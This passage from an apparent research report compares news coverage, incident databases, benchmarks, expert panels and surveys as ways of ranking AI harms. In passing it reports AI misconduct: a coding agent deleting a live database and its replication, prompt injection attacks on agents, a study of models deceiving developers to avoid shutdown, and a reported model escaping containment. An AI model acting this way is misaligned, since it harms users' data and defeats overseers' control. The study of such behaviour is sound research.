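If the press publishes four times as many articles about AI fraud as about overreliance, coverage gives the weights in the top row, and A looks safer. Reversing the weights makes A's score almost twice as high as B's, although each model's behaviour is the same in every row. The weights can change the ranking only because each model is better at one of the two kinds of test.

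To choose between A and B, a regulator would need to know how often each situation arises and how bad each failure is, and an article count measures neither. Suppose that, in a month, users have 100,000 conversations in which someone could misuse the model for fraud and 900,000 in which they might rely on it too much. If the models fail as often in use as in the tests, A fails 92,000 times and B fails 42,000 times. A would be the safer choice only if a fraud failure were more than 13.5 times as harmful as an overreliance failure.

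The assumption that failure rates in use match those in tests is doubtful, and better weights cannot correct a test that measures the wrong thing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, warns that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

### Incidents involving children

The most direct comparison between news incidents and what benchmarks test is about children. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's AIM, 141 from the AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID.

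Two researchers coded the incidents by hand. Where the reports allowed it, they recorded one harm to the child and one wider harm to society. They also chose one main failure, the one most directly connected with the harm:

- 779 incidents (59%) involved how people or organisations deployed the system, for example by offering it in a setting unsuitable for children.
- 297 (22%) involved misuse.
- 196 (15%) involved the model's own behaviour, such as errors or made-up information.
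- 59 (4%) involved the handling of private data.

Jiao and colleagues conclude that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm, and they describe three cases that tests of single outputs would miss. In Almendralejo, Spain, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so protections for its users could not have helped them. In the Character.AI case, the 14-year-old had talked to the chatbot for months before his suicide. Each reply might have passed a safety test even if the whole relationship was dangerous. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector made an ordinary error, but nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police acted.

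These cases show convincingly that testing a model is not enough. But the 59% figure is not the share of incidents that benchmarks would miss. Jiao and colleagues did not record who had made or run each system, or compare the incidents with benchmark scores. Some of the failures they attribute to deployment could also show up in a test. For example, Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. A benchmark could include prompts stating that the user is 13 and check the model's replies.

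The failure codes are uncertain too. In a sample of 150 incidents, the two coders' agreement on the main failure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The reporting may overrepresent deployment failures, because a reporter can easily learn that a school used a detector without human checks but can seldom find out what was wrong with the detector's training data.

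Harms that are easy to report appear most often. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together account for 447 incidents, a third of the total. Addiction and compulsive use account for 79, and desensitisation has its own code but no incidents. Jiao and colleagues say that this ranking describes public reporting and does not mean that sexualisation outweighs dependency or subtle persuasion, which build up in private. The data also contains no child's own account, because every case reached the researchers through a journalist, lawyer, regulator or other third party.

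They nevertheless cite the counts as the basis for several policy priorities, such as requiring consent before a system generates images of real people. That measure would be justified even if there were far fewer incidents, because the harm is severe and the cases show how it happens. The counts give much weaker support for ranking it above a measure against dependency.

### Tests that recreate reported cases

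Le Jeune and colleagues used *RealHarm* to test whether existing safety filters would have caught the 68 reported failures. They also rewrote each conversation so that the chatbot behaved properly, to measure how often the filters raised false alarms. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 8 of the 68 and raised no false alarms. LLM Guard, which combines several methods, caught 52 but also flagged 40% of the safe conversations it checked. GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, caught 61 and raised five false alarms when given a list of hazards. It may have had an advantage because it had also written the first drafts of the safe versions.

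The experiment shows that several widely used filters miss real failures, but not what share of all failures they miss. Le Jeune and colleagues say that the dataset is too small to serve as a quantitative benchmark. They also found that damage to reputation was the main harm to companies in almost 90% of incidents. Failures that the public never hears about can hardly damage a reputation, and they acknowledge that relying on public reports probably influenced this result.

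Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took three cases for each of the six harms and used a language model to turn each case into 120 scenarios with users of different ages, genders and incomes. They ran the resulting 2,160 scenarios as long conversations with four models. Another language model judged that 37% of the replies it rated made the simulated user's situation worse.

Press coverage decides which harms are in the test but not how much each one counts, because every harm has the same number of cases. The variations also make the test less dependent on the few people whose stories reached the news. But one researcher with a background in psychology checked only a random subset of the scenarios for clinical plausibility. The judge rated each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could miss harm that builds up gradually. The 37% figure covers replies to simulated people in a crisis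 and does not measure how often real users come to harm.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough check of reported causes. They studied incidents involving AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as deleting files or sending payments. They compared each of 253 reports with the most detailed source they could find. They confirmed 168 as recorded and corrected 76, usually changing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two reports contradicted their sources. In one, the headline was that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

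Wang and colleagues then rebuilt 96 of the incidents offline. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, reportedly because its development work used the same database as the live site. In the replication, an agent has to fix a bug, and running the usual tests wipes the live records. A control version is identical except that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions, which is good evidence that the shared database was a real danger.

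Across all 108 replications, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% in the control versions. Wang and colleagues eventually reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but some required older or weaker models, more time or extra details.

A replication can confirm what caused an incident but doesn't measure how common that cause is. The researchers put the hazard into every incident session, so a 30% failure rate means an agent often makes the mistake when the hazard is present. Someone would still have to find out how many companies let agents work on a live database.

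### What reported cases can add to a benchmark

Reported cases are particularly useful for finding kinds of failure that test designers have overlooked. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public records of events involving agents and compares them with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 test cases. Every InjecAgent case involves prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm.

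Wang and colleagues found a similar gap. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm in normal use. Sixty-two of those incidents involved no attacker. Both collections depend on public reports, so they may miss the same kinds of cases, but even a biased sample can prove that a benchmark has left something out.

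Kumar and colleagues say that the number of records in their registry should not determine which tests get priority. Tests can also define failure using a more authoritative source than a news story. Sharifullina (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, built a benchmark from decisions in which courts had found someone guilty of practising law without authorisation, and used it to test 23 chatbot models. A court decision gives a reason why particular conduct broke the law, but courts hear only the disputes that people bring to them.

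### A language model trained on news

*Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2024) is the clearest case of researchers using news as an alignment target. They wanted to help developers anticipate the harm a new product might do, and hoped that news would add concerns that expert assessors overlook.

They collected 91,930 English-language articles from 266 news sites in 30 countries, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Almost two-thirds came from the United States and India. A language model found negative impacts in 17,590 of the articles and wrote 37,689 pairs, each with a description of an AI technology and one of its reported impacts.

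Allaham and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two existing models, GPT-3 and Mistral 7B, on most of the pairs and kept 514 pairs for testing. They then gave the 514 descriptions to these two models and to two they had not fine-tuned, GPT-4 and an instruction-following version of Mistral 7B. Each model generated one negative impact per description.

The small tuned Mistral model came close to the much larger GPT-4 in quality but was less reliable. All 514 of GPT-4's answers described a negative impact, compared with 467 of the tuned model's. The researchers rated 88% of those 467 as very relevant to what the technology does, compared with 75% of GPT-4's answers. Including the failed answers lowers the tuned model's figure to 80%, still slightly higher than GPT-4's.

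The table shows how often seven of the ten impact categories appeared in the news test data and in the two models' answers.

| Category | News test data | GPT-4 | Tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts | 42.0% | 26.7% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts | 9.9% | 24.5% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 6.4% |
| Security | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0.9% |
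| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 3.0% |

GPT-4 produced nothing in the last two categories, while the tuned model covered both. Given a description of driverless cars, the tuned model's output included the risk that the cars might be less cautious than people and cause more accidents. GPT-4's output listed lost jobs for drivers but not this obvious danger, so a developer relying on GPT-4 alone could miss it.

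The gap is smaller than it looks, however. The two categories together make up 16 of the 514 test pairs, or about 3%. Each model could give only one impact per technology, so GPT-4 may have been able to name accidents but ranked job losses higher. Asking for ten impacts would have been a fairer test of what it could not produce. The tuned model was also weaker on security, with only about three answers to GPT-4's 18.

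Allaham and colleagues note that the research literature discusses alienation and loss of agency (control over one's own choices). They did not find these harms in the news data used for training, at least at the level of detail they examined, and the tuned models did not generate them. More articles from the same sources would probably not have helped much, because a model trained to imitate news also learns to reproduce its omissions.

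### Whether matching the news is success

By one measure, the fine-tuning worked. About 10% of the tuned Mistral model's answers would have to move to a different category to match the news across all ten categories, compared with about 28% of GPT-4's. Whether a closer match to the news is an improvement depends on what the model is for.

A close match to the news is useful to developers who want to know which objections a new product is likely to face in public. As evidence of which harms are likely, the match is circular, because the test pairs come from the same articles as the training pairs. Suppose overreliance causes 30% of the harm from a technology but gets 5% of the coverage. A model that mentions it 5% of the time would match the news perfectly, and one that mentions it 30% of the time would look biased.

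Allaham and colleagues compare the models with the news to illustrate bias in language models, but they warn that the news has political, geographic and other biases which their method does not correct. They suggest that people could deliberately change the training data, for example by adding more environmental impacts if they agreed that these deserved more attention. That would be more open than leaving the choice to editors, but people would need something other than the news to decide how much to add. Allaham and colleagues present the models as support for human assessors, not a replacement.

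A better test of the model would use evidence from outside the news. Researchers could give it descriptions of products from several years ago and check whether it predicts harms that investigators or measurements later confirmed. They could also let it give many answers and count how many of the harms on an independently compiled list it finds.

### Learning what people think

News is a more natural target for a model that predicts opinion. In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, an early language model, on what different audiences read, watched or heard. For the COVID-19 pandemic, they used a week of coverage from outlets such as Fox News or the New York Times. They then had each model fill a gap in a sentence, such as whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary", and compared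 its predictions with the answers of people who mainly used that outlet.

The models' scores correlated at 0.46 with the survey answers, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training. Predictions also improved when the researchers accounted for how closely people followed the news. The correlation leaves most of the variation in opinion unexplained, but the comparison is valid because the surveys directly measure what the models were supposed to predict.

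The surveys cannot show whether closing businesses saved lives. A model could correctly predict that 62% of an outlet's readers consider closures necessary without any evidence about infections. Similarly, a model trained on AI news might accurately predict that people worry more about deepfakes than about dependence on chatbots. A government could use that prediction to plan public information, but it would need other evidence to decide which problem does more harm.

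Training on text about AI can also change how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small language models from scratch with different amounts of writing about AI. They gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving developers to avoid being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31%, while adding artificial documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

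The good examples also affected answers to questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, but the bad examples did not. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the model trained on good examples still behaved best. The model trained on bad examples behaved better than the ordinary model, although bad examples added late in training had a lasting effect.

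This is only indirect evidence about newspapers, since the text that Tice and colleagues removed included science fiction and technical research as well as news, and their models were far smaller than today's leading ones. But it raises a problem for anyone who trains models on reports of AI misbehaviour. Allaham and colleagues wanted a model to describe harms, but a model can also learn to reproduce the behaviour it describes, so researchers would need to test both its descriptions and its behaviour.

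### When publicity moves the target

If coverage sets the weights in a benchmark, anyone who can influence coverage can influence the result. Suppose newspapers publish 55 articles about AI fraud and 45 about overreliance, and the benchmark uses these shares as weights. Of the two invented models above, B looks safer, with a score of 5.1% against A's 5.6%. A's maker then runs a publicity campaign that leads to 15 more articles about fraud, which could all be true. The weight on fraud rises to about 0.61, and A now looks safer, with 5.13% against B's 5.22%, although neither model has changed.

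A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main sample, many of them demonstrations of possible attacks. Excluding that site raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%. Using these records as weights would let one site's interests affect every agent's score, even if no one intended it.

Companies can also influence severity ratings by keeping failures quiet. On a scale like the one in *RealHarm*, a failure that stays out of the press can count as low severity even if it hurts as many people as one that gets coverage. A company could therefore improve its apparent record by settling complaints confidentially instead of fixing the product.

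The weights affect engineering decisions too. With a weight of 0.8 on fraud, A's maker improves its score by 0.8 points if it cuts fraud failures from 2% to 1%. Cutting overreliance failures from 10% to 7% gains only 0.6 points, although it might prevent far more harm. If developers prioritise the changes that raise their scores most, models will improve most on the risks that were in the news when someone set the weights.

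Publicity can also correct a mistake, as when a campaign by bereaved families draws attention to a danger that companies and experts had ignored. A benchmark would be worse if its developers never responded to such campaigns, because the families' evidence is a good reason to add a test. The test's weight should depend on how many people face the danger and how badly it hurts them, not on whether the campaign succeeds.

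Benchmark designers can make manipulation harder by publishing the score for each category and the weights at which the ranking changes. Readers would then know that the choice between A and B depends on whether fraud deserves more than 60% of the weight. Designers can also fix the weights before testing any model, but weights based on old coverage go out of date. For example, the press's low ranking of emotional dependence on chatbots became outdated once families began to sue.

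## Expert panels and public surveys as alternative rankings

Instead of relying on press coverage, benchmark designers could set weights, and regulators could set priorities, by surveying experts on AI risks or the public exposed to them. Both groups can rank harms that have never made the news, but their rankings have biases of their own.

### How the Delphi study worked

In the Delphi method, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and explain their answers. Between rounds, the organisers show everyone the range of answers and the explanations, and each expert can revise. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and the explanations help reveal when experts disagree only because they read a question differently.

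Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. They recruited by email, through professional networks and other participants, and with a public form for self-nomination. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

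The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Allaham and colleagues had used the repository's seven broader domains to sort news articles. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. "Substantial" harm includes 1 to 99 deaths, and "severe" harm includes up to a million. "Catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or an intangible harm that the researchers considered comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

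They did this for two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no measures against AI risks. In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce these risks.

### What the experts concluded

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe under pragmatic mitigations.

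| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Probability of catastrophe | 95% interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

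Dangerous capabilities are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system pursuing the wrong goals. Competitive dynamics are races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment, and none fell below 5%.

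The order of the top five is much less certain than the finding that all five are serious. Their mean severities differ by only 0.05 points, and most of the intervals overlap.

The ranking also depends on the measure. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) lists the five risks with the highest mean severity but presents them as the most likely to end in catastrophe. Figures elsewhere in the study imply probabilities of about 17% for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones and about 14% for governance failure, both higher than the 12.8% for false information.

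To calculate mean severity, the researchers numbered the levels from 1 to 5 and weighted each by its probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%, from negligible to catastrophic, has a mean severity of 2.55. This method treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. If the harm is deaths, the first risk kills at most 99 people, and the second kills at least 500,000 on average.

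The averages hide a lot of disagreement. The intervals in the table show how precisely the study estimated the mean, but they give little indication of how far apart the experts were. If eight experts out of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the other two put it at 87.5%, the mean would be 21.5%, although nobody gave an answer near it. Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI.

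The experts also disagreed about what mattered most. When all of them chose three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. Power centralisation followed with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth in this vote but 20th by severity.

### Experts and newspapers compared

The next table compares the panel's results with the share of AI risk articles in the six-country news sample that mention each domain. It matches the 24 risks to the seven domains using the list in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

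| Domain | Share of articles | Risks the experts rated | Risks in the experts' top five by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.1% | 6 | Competitive dynamics, power centralisation |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33.1% | 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.1% | 3 | None |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 19.1% | 6 | Dangerous capabilities |
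| Misinformation | 19.0% | 2 | False information |
| Privacy and security | 14.9% | 2 | None |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.3% | 2 | None |

The experts estimated harm over the next five years, whereas the articles mostly describe events that had already happened or that someone feared. In the press ranking, an article about one unfair loan refusal counts as much as an article about a possible pandemic. The articles date from January 2022 to October 2024, and the experts finished in November 2025, when AI systems were more capable and more widely used.

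The domains also differ in size. A domain with six risks is more likely to have one in the top five than a domain with two, just as a broad domain attracts more articles. The top five includes two socioeconomic risks, which is only slightly more than the 1.25 expected by chance given the domain's size.

Even allowing for these cautions, the press and the experts differ most clearly in how they rank discrimination relative to system safety. The press covered the two about equally, but the experts put none of the three discrimination risks in their top five, while system safety includes dangerous capabilities and misaligned AI. Finer news categories would probably widen the gap, because many articles about system safety concern ordinary errors. In the related study of 27 countries, only 7.2% of articles mentioned existential risks. The panel's later date may explain part of the difference,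 but the experts' focus on catastrophe probably explains more, since discrimination can harm millions of people without any single case looking like a disaster.

Misuse is prominent in both the press and expert rankings, though for partly different reasons. News coverage of misuse includes deepfakes, scams and political disinformation, whereas the experts rank weapons and cyberattacks as the leading misuse risk. The agreement therefore supports focusing on misuse in general, but it doesn't show which kind deserves the most attention.

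Both rankings put human-computer interaction low, at least when the panel's ranking is based on its severity scores. The experts scored severity after families had begun to sue chatbot companies over suicides, so they cannot have missed the problem entirely. A scale that reserves its top level for a million deaths may be a poor measure of harm that happens to one person at a time. Overreliance rose twelve places when the experts could choose their concerns freely.

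### Problems with the panel

Expert panels have to meet the same requirements for a ground truth as newspapers. The panel covers different harms better than the press does, because someone has to rate every risk on the list, including those that have never produced a news story. But the list still limits what the experts can say. The severity scale had no place for harm to AI systems or animals, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the low score for AI welfare doesn't mean the experts judged it unimportant.

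The choice of panel members matters more, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks and to volunteer for a survey about them. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through other participants, and 163 completed the survey. Among participants whose region is known, 79% came from Europe or North America.

Letting experts rate only their own fields has a similar drawback, since someone may specialise in cyberattacks because they consider them especially dangerous. Different people also rated different risks, so a gap between the ratings for environmental harm and cyberattacks may partly reflect differences between the two groups of specialists. The vote on top concerns avoids this second problem because everyone saw the whole list, but people had to judge subjects they knew less about.

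A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Nobody can check this for the panel's forecasts before 2030, and a few rare catastrophes would be too few to test them. Saeri and colleagues say the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They also cite research in which subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records.

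They describe the panel's estimates as broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose match, since a true probability of 2.2% is within an order of magnitude of 21.5%. Forecasting tournaments have given much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths.

MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the probabilities of individual risks into one overall probability, because one event could belong to several categories. A disease designed with AI, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but this calculation doesn't hold when the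 categories overlap.

#### What counts as a catastrophe

The probabilities depend heavily on the $100 billion threshold. An early version of the survey set the threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion. The researchers raised it after a trial with six experts because some risks, including cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and one participant asked where to put them.

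In another comment, $20 billion a year counted as catastrophic, apparently as $100 billion spread over five years. By that measure, steady losses from AI scams could qualify. A participant also pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year would together lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, even if society as a whole became richer. Experts who imagined a single event were answering a different question from those who added up five years of losses.

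Little of this appears in headlines. An Axios article opened by reporting a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. The article gives the full definition further down, but someone who read only the first sentence would not know that the estimate includes purely financial losses.

#### Experts read the news too

The panel is not fully independent of press coverage. One participant supported a rating of toxic content with a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbots. Another quoted an NPR report about a father who told the US Senate how ChatGPT had discussed suicide with his 16-year-old son. A third mentioned a story from social media about a coding agent that had deleted part of a company's database.

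The Delphi method can spread the influence of such stories because the organisers share experts' explanations with the other participants. An article that one person read in September could affect many people's ratings in October. This may improve the ratings if the article contains good evidence, but it makes agreement between the panel and the press less informative.

The experts also used evidence that most newspaper readers never see. Some cited security tests they had run, medical formulas that work less well for certain patients, or measurements of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The differences between the two rankings also suggest that the experts were not simply repeating the news.

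A panel's judgement can also go out of date. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped its containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios mentioned the break-in when it covered the Delphi study the following week. Experts who answered the same questions after the break-in might have given higher probabilities for cyberattacks, either because they had learned something from it or because a vivid example was fresh in their minds.

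Despite these problems, the panel is better suited than an article count to ranking possible catastrophes. Its members estimate probability and severity directly, and other people can examine their explanations. The panel's figures are most useful for deciding which risks to investigate further. They are too uncertain to justify, for example, spending 20% more on a risk rated at 18% than on one rated at 15%.

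### What the public fears and what it has experienced

Public surveys can avoid one of the panel's main weaknesses by drawing a representative sample. Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. It found that 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. In both groups, 55% had that level of concern about biased decisions. For job losses, 56% of the public did, but only 25% of the experts.

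Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at AI conferences, whereas the Delphi study recruited specialists in AI risk. The Delphi experts put the chance of catastrophe from unemployment and inequality at 11%, even with mitigations. The two surveys asked different questions, so their figures are not directly comparable, but expert opinion may depend a good deal on the choice of experts.

Pew's questions measure concern. A person can be very worried about losing a job to AI without knowing anyone who has lost one, so the answers can't show how many jobs AI has eliminated.

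Questions about personal experience come closer to measuring harm. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom in late 2024, of whom 67% said they had encountered some form of AI-related harm at least a few times. The most commonly reported harms were false information (61%), financial fraud (58%) and deepfakes (58%).

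These figures show that contact with such material is widespread, which no collection of news reports could establish. They don't mean that 58% of people have lost money to AI fraud, since someone who deletes a suspicious message has encountered an attempted fraud but suffered little harm. People also can't always tell whether AI was involved, and people who believed a deepfake was real will not report having seen one.

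A narrower question would give a better estimate. Suppose a survey asks 2,000 adults whether they lost money in the past year to a caller using a cloned voice, and 20 say yes. In a country with 50 million adults, that 1% would be about 500,000 victims. Allowing for sampling error, the true number is probably between about 280,000 and 720,000. That range is wide, but a newspaper count of perhaps 50 cases would be thousands of times too low.

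Mistaken survey answers are a particular problem for rare harms. If 0.5% of adults had lost money to a voice-cloning scam, and another 0.5% wrongly blamed a cloned voice for an ordinary scam, the estimate would be twice the true figure. Follow-up questions about the call and the payment could remove some of these errors.

Even a careful survey will miss some harms, because people can't report harms they don't know about and those who died can't answer. A survey about the past year also can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Surveys of personal experience are most informative about harms that are common and recognisable and that leave the victim able to describe them, such as fraud, harassment and some privacy violations.

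### The democratic argument

A government may have good reason to listen to public concern even when that concern is a poor estimate of harm, because people have a claim to influence decisions about risks that others impose on them. The Delphi experts judged that AI users and the wider public are the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but that AI developers, governments and standards bodies are mainly responsible for reducing them.

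Ranking risks also requires value judgements that experts have no special authority to make. Someone can know how facial recognition works without knowing how many wrongful arrests are as bad as one death. The Delphi scale places deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy on the same five levels, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that harms on the same level may not be equally severe. They suggest that a worldwide authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that defines a catastrophe. Citizens could reasonably want a say in such comparisons.

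Allaham and colleagues see news as one way to bring society's priorities into risk assessment. They argue that coverage can add indicators of "societal importance" to expert judgement, and that good journalism includes activists, civilians and others a technical assessment might leave out. News is also cheap to monitor and appears every day, while a survey usually covers only risks its designers thought of.

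These are good reasons to read the news when designing a survey, but weaker reasons to use article counts as a measure of what the public wants, since editors also consider other things when choosing stories. Survey organisers can ask a representative sample directly, including people who never read a newspaper, and can distinguish how worried people are from what they want the government to do.

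Press coverage influences public opinion, so a survey may still reflect the press's priorities indirectly. A deliberative panel can reduce this problem. Its organisers select citizens, usually by lottery, and give them several days to hear evidence, question experts with different views and discuss what they would recommend. The results show what people think after learning about a risk, which may differ from their first reaction to a headline.

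Deliberative panels are small and expensive, and organisers can influence the result through their choice of speakers and background material. Publishing that material and letting people with opposing views help choose it would make bias easier to detect. A large survey could then test whether the wider public shares the panel's conclusions.

Public concern should carry the most weight where the disagreement is about values. If citizens consider secret monitoring at work worse than an equally costly billing error, a regulator can reasonably give it higher priority. But if they believe that cloned-voice fraud is more common than ordinary card fraud, the regulator should check the number of cases before moving money from card fraud to cloned-voice fraud.

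## Measured rates from reports, company data and controlled tests

To find out how common a harm is, a regulator needs a rate, which is the number of harms divided by the exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held. Crash reports, company data, legal claims and controlled tests can supply parts of this rate without relying on editors' choices. But these sources also have gaps, and publicity affects some of them.

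### A method for incomplete data

Mengesha and colleagues designed a general method for estimating such rates from public data and used it to study chatbots and self-harm. An analyst first writes a question with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. In the self-harm study, the subject is conversations between Americans and chatbots. The opportunity for harm occurs when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Restricting the subject to teenagers, or the risk event to deaths, would change the question and could change the trend.

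The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there is none, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too weak, asks experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than two orders of magnitude, or the experts can't agree, the analyst abstains. Confidence in the result equals confidence in the weaker estimate.

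The two trends together determine the category:

| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is unclassifiable. The categories show only the direction of a trend, not its size. A harm can be "mitigating" and still hurt more people every year if use grows faster than harm.

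### The self-harm estimate step by step

News reports were of little use for estimating the number of harmful conversations, since the cleaned AIM data contained only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues therefore built their estimate from company figures and web statistics:

- ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States.
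- ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75% to 60%. Scaling up by that share gave 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
- OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, applied to every week, gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
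- From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million conversations with undesired replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

The change in harm per relevant conversation is therefore:

**(4 ÷ 12) ÷ (2.4 ÷ 4) = 0.33 ÷ 0.60 = 0.56**

Harm per conversation fell by 44%, but total harm rose by about two-thirds because the number of relevant conversations tripled. The paper inverts the fraction when calculating the fall, printing 3/1.7 = 0.55 (3/1.7 is about 1.8), but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

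The yearly totals do not show how harm changed within 2025. For January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million users is 51,000 conversations a week, and 60% of those is about 31,000. For December 2025, 0.15% of 243 million is about 365,000, and 8% of those is about 29,000. On these assumptions, weekly harm rose steeply until July 2025 and then fell to roughly its January 2024 level, although use had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such a reversal within a period.

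### What the self-harm estimate assumes

The estimate assumes that OpenAI's October 2025 rate of 0.15% held for two years and for every chatbot. This is doubtful for companion services such as Character.AI, which attract many teenagers and tend to agree with their users. The weekly rate also counts a user only once if they have several relevant conversations in a week, and counts a conversation twice if it continues into a second week.

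A more serious problem is that Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's rates of undesired replies to all relevant conversations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The figures of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot. They also count as "undesired" any reply that does not fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, and such a reply may be much less serious than one that encourages suicide.

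The trend is more reliable than the totals. If ordinary conversations went wrong only a tenth as often as those in the tests, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, but harm per conversation would still have fallen by 44%. The 44% figure holds only if the tests overstate harm by the same factor for old and new models.

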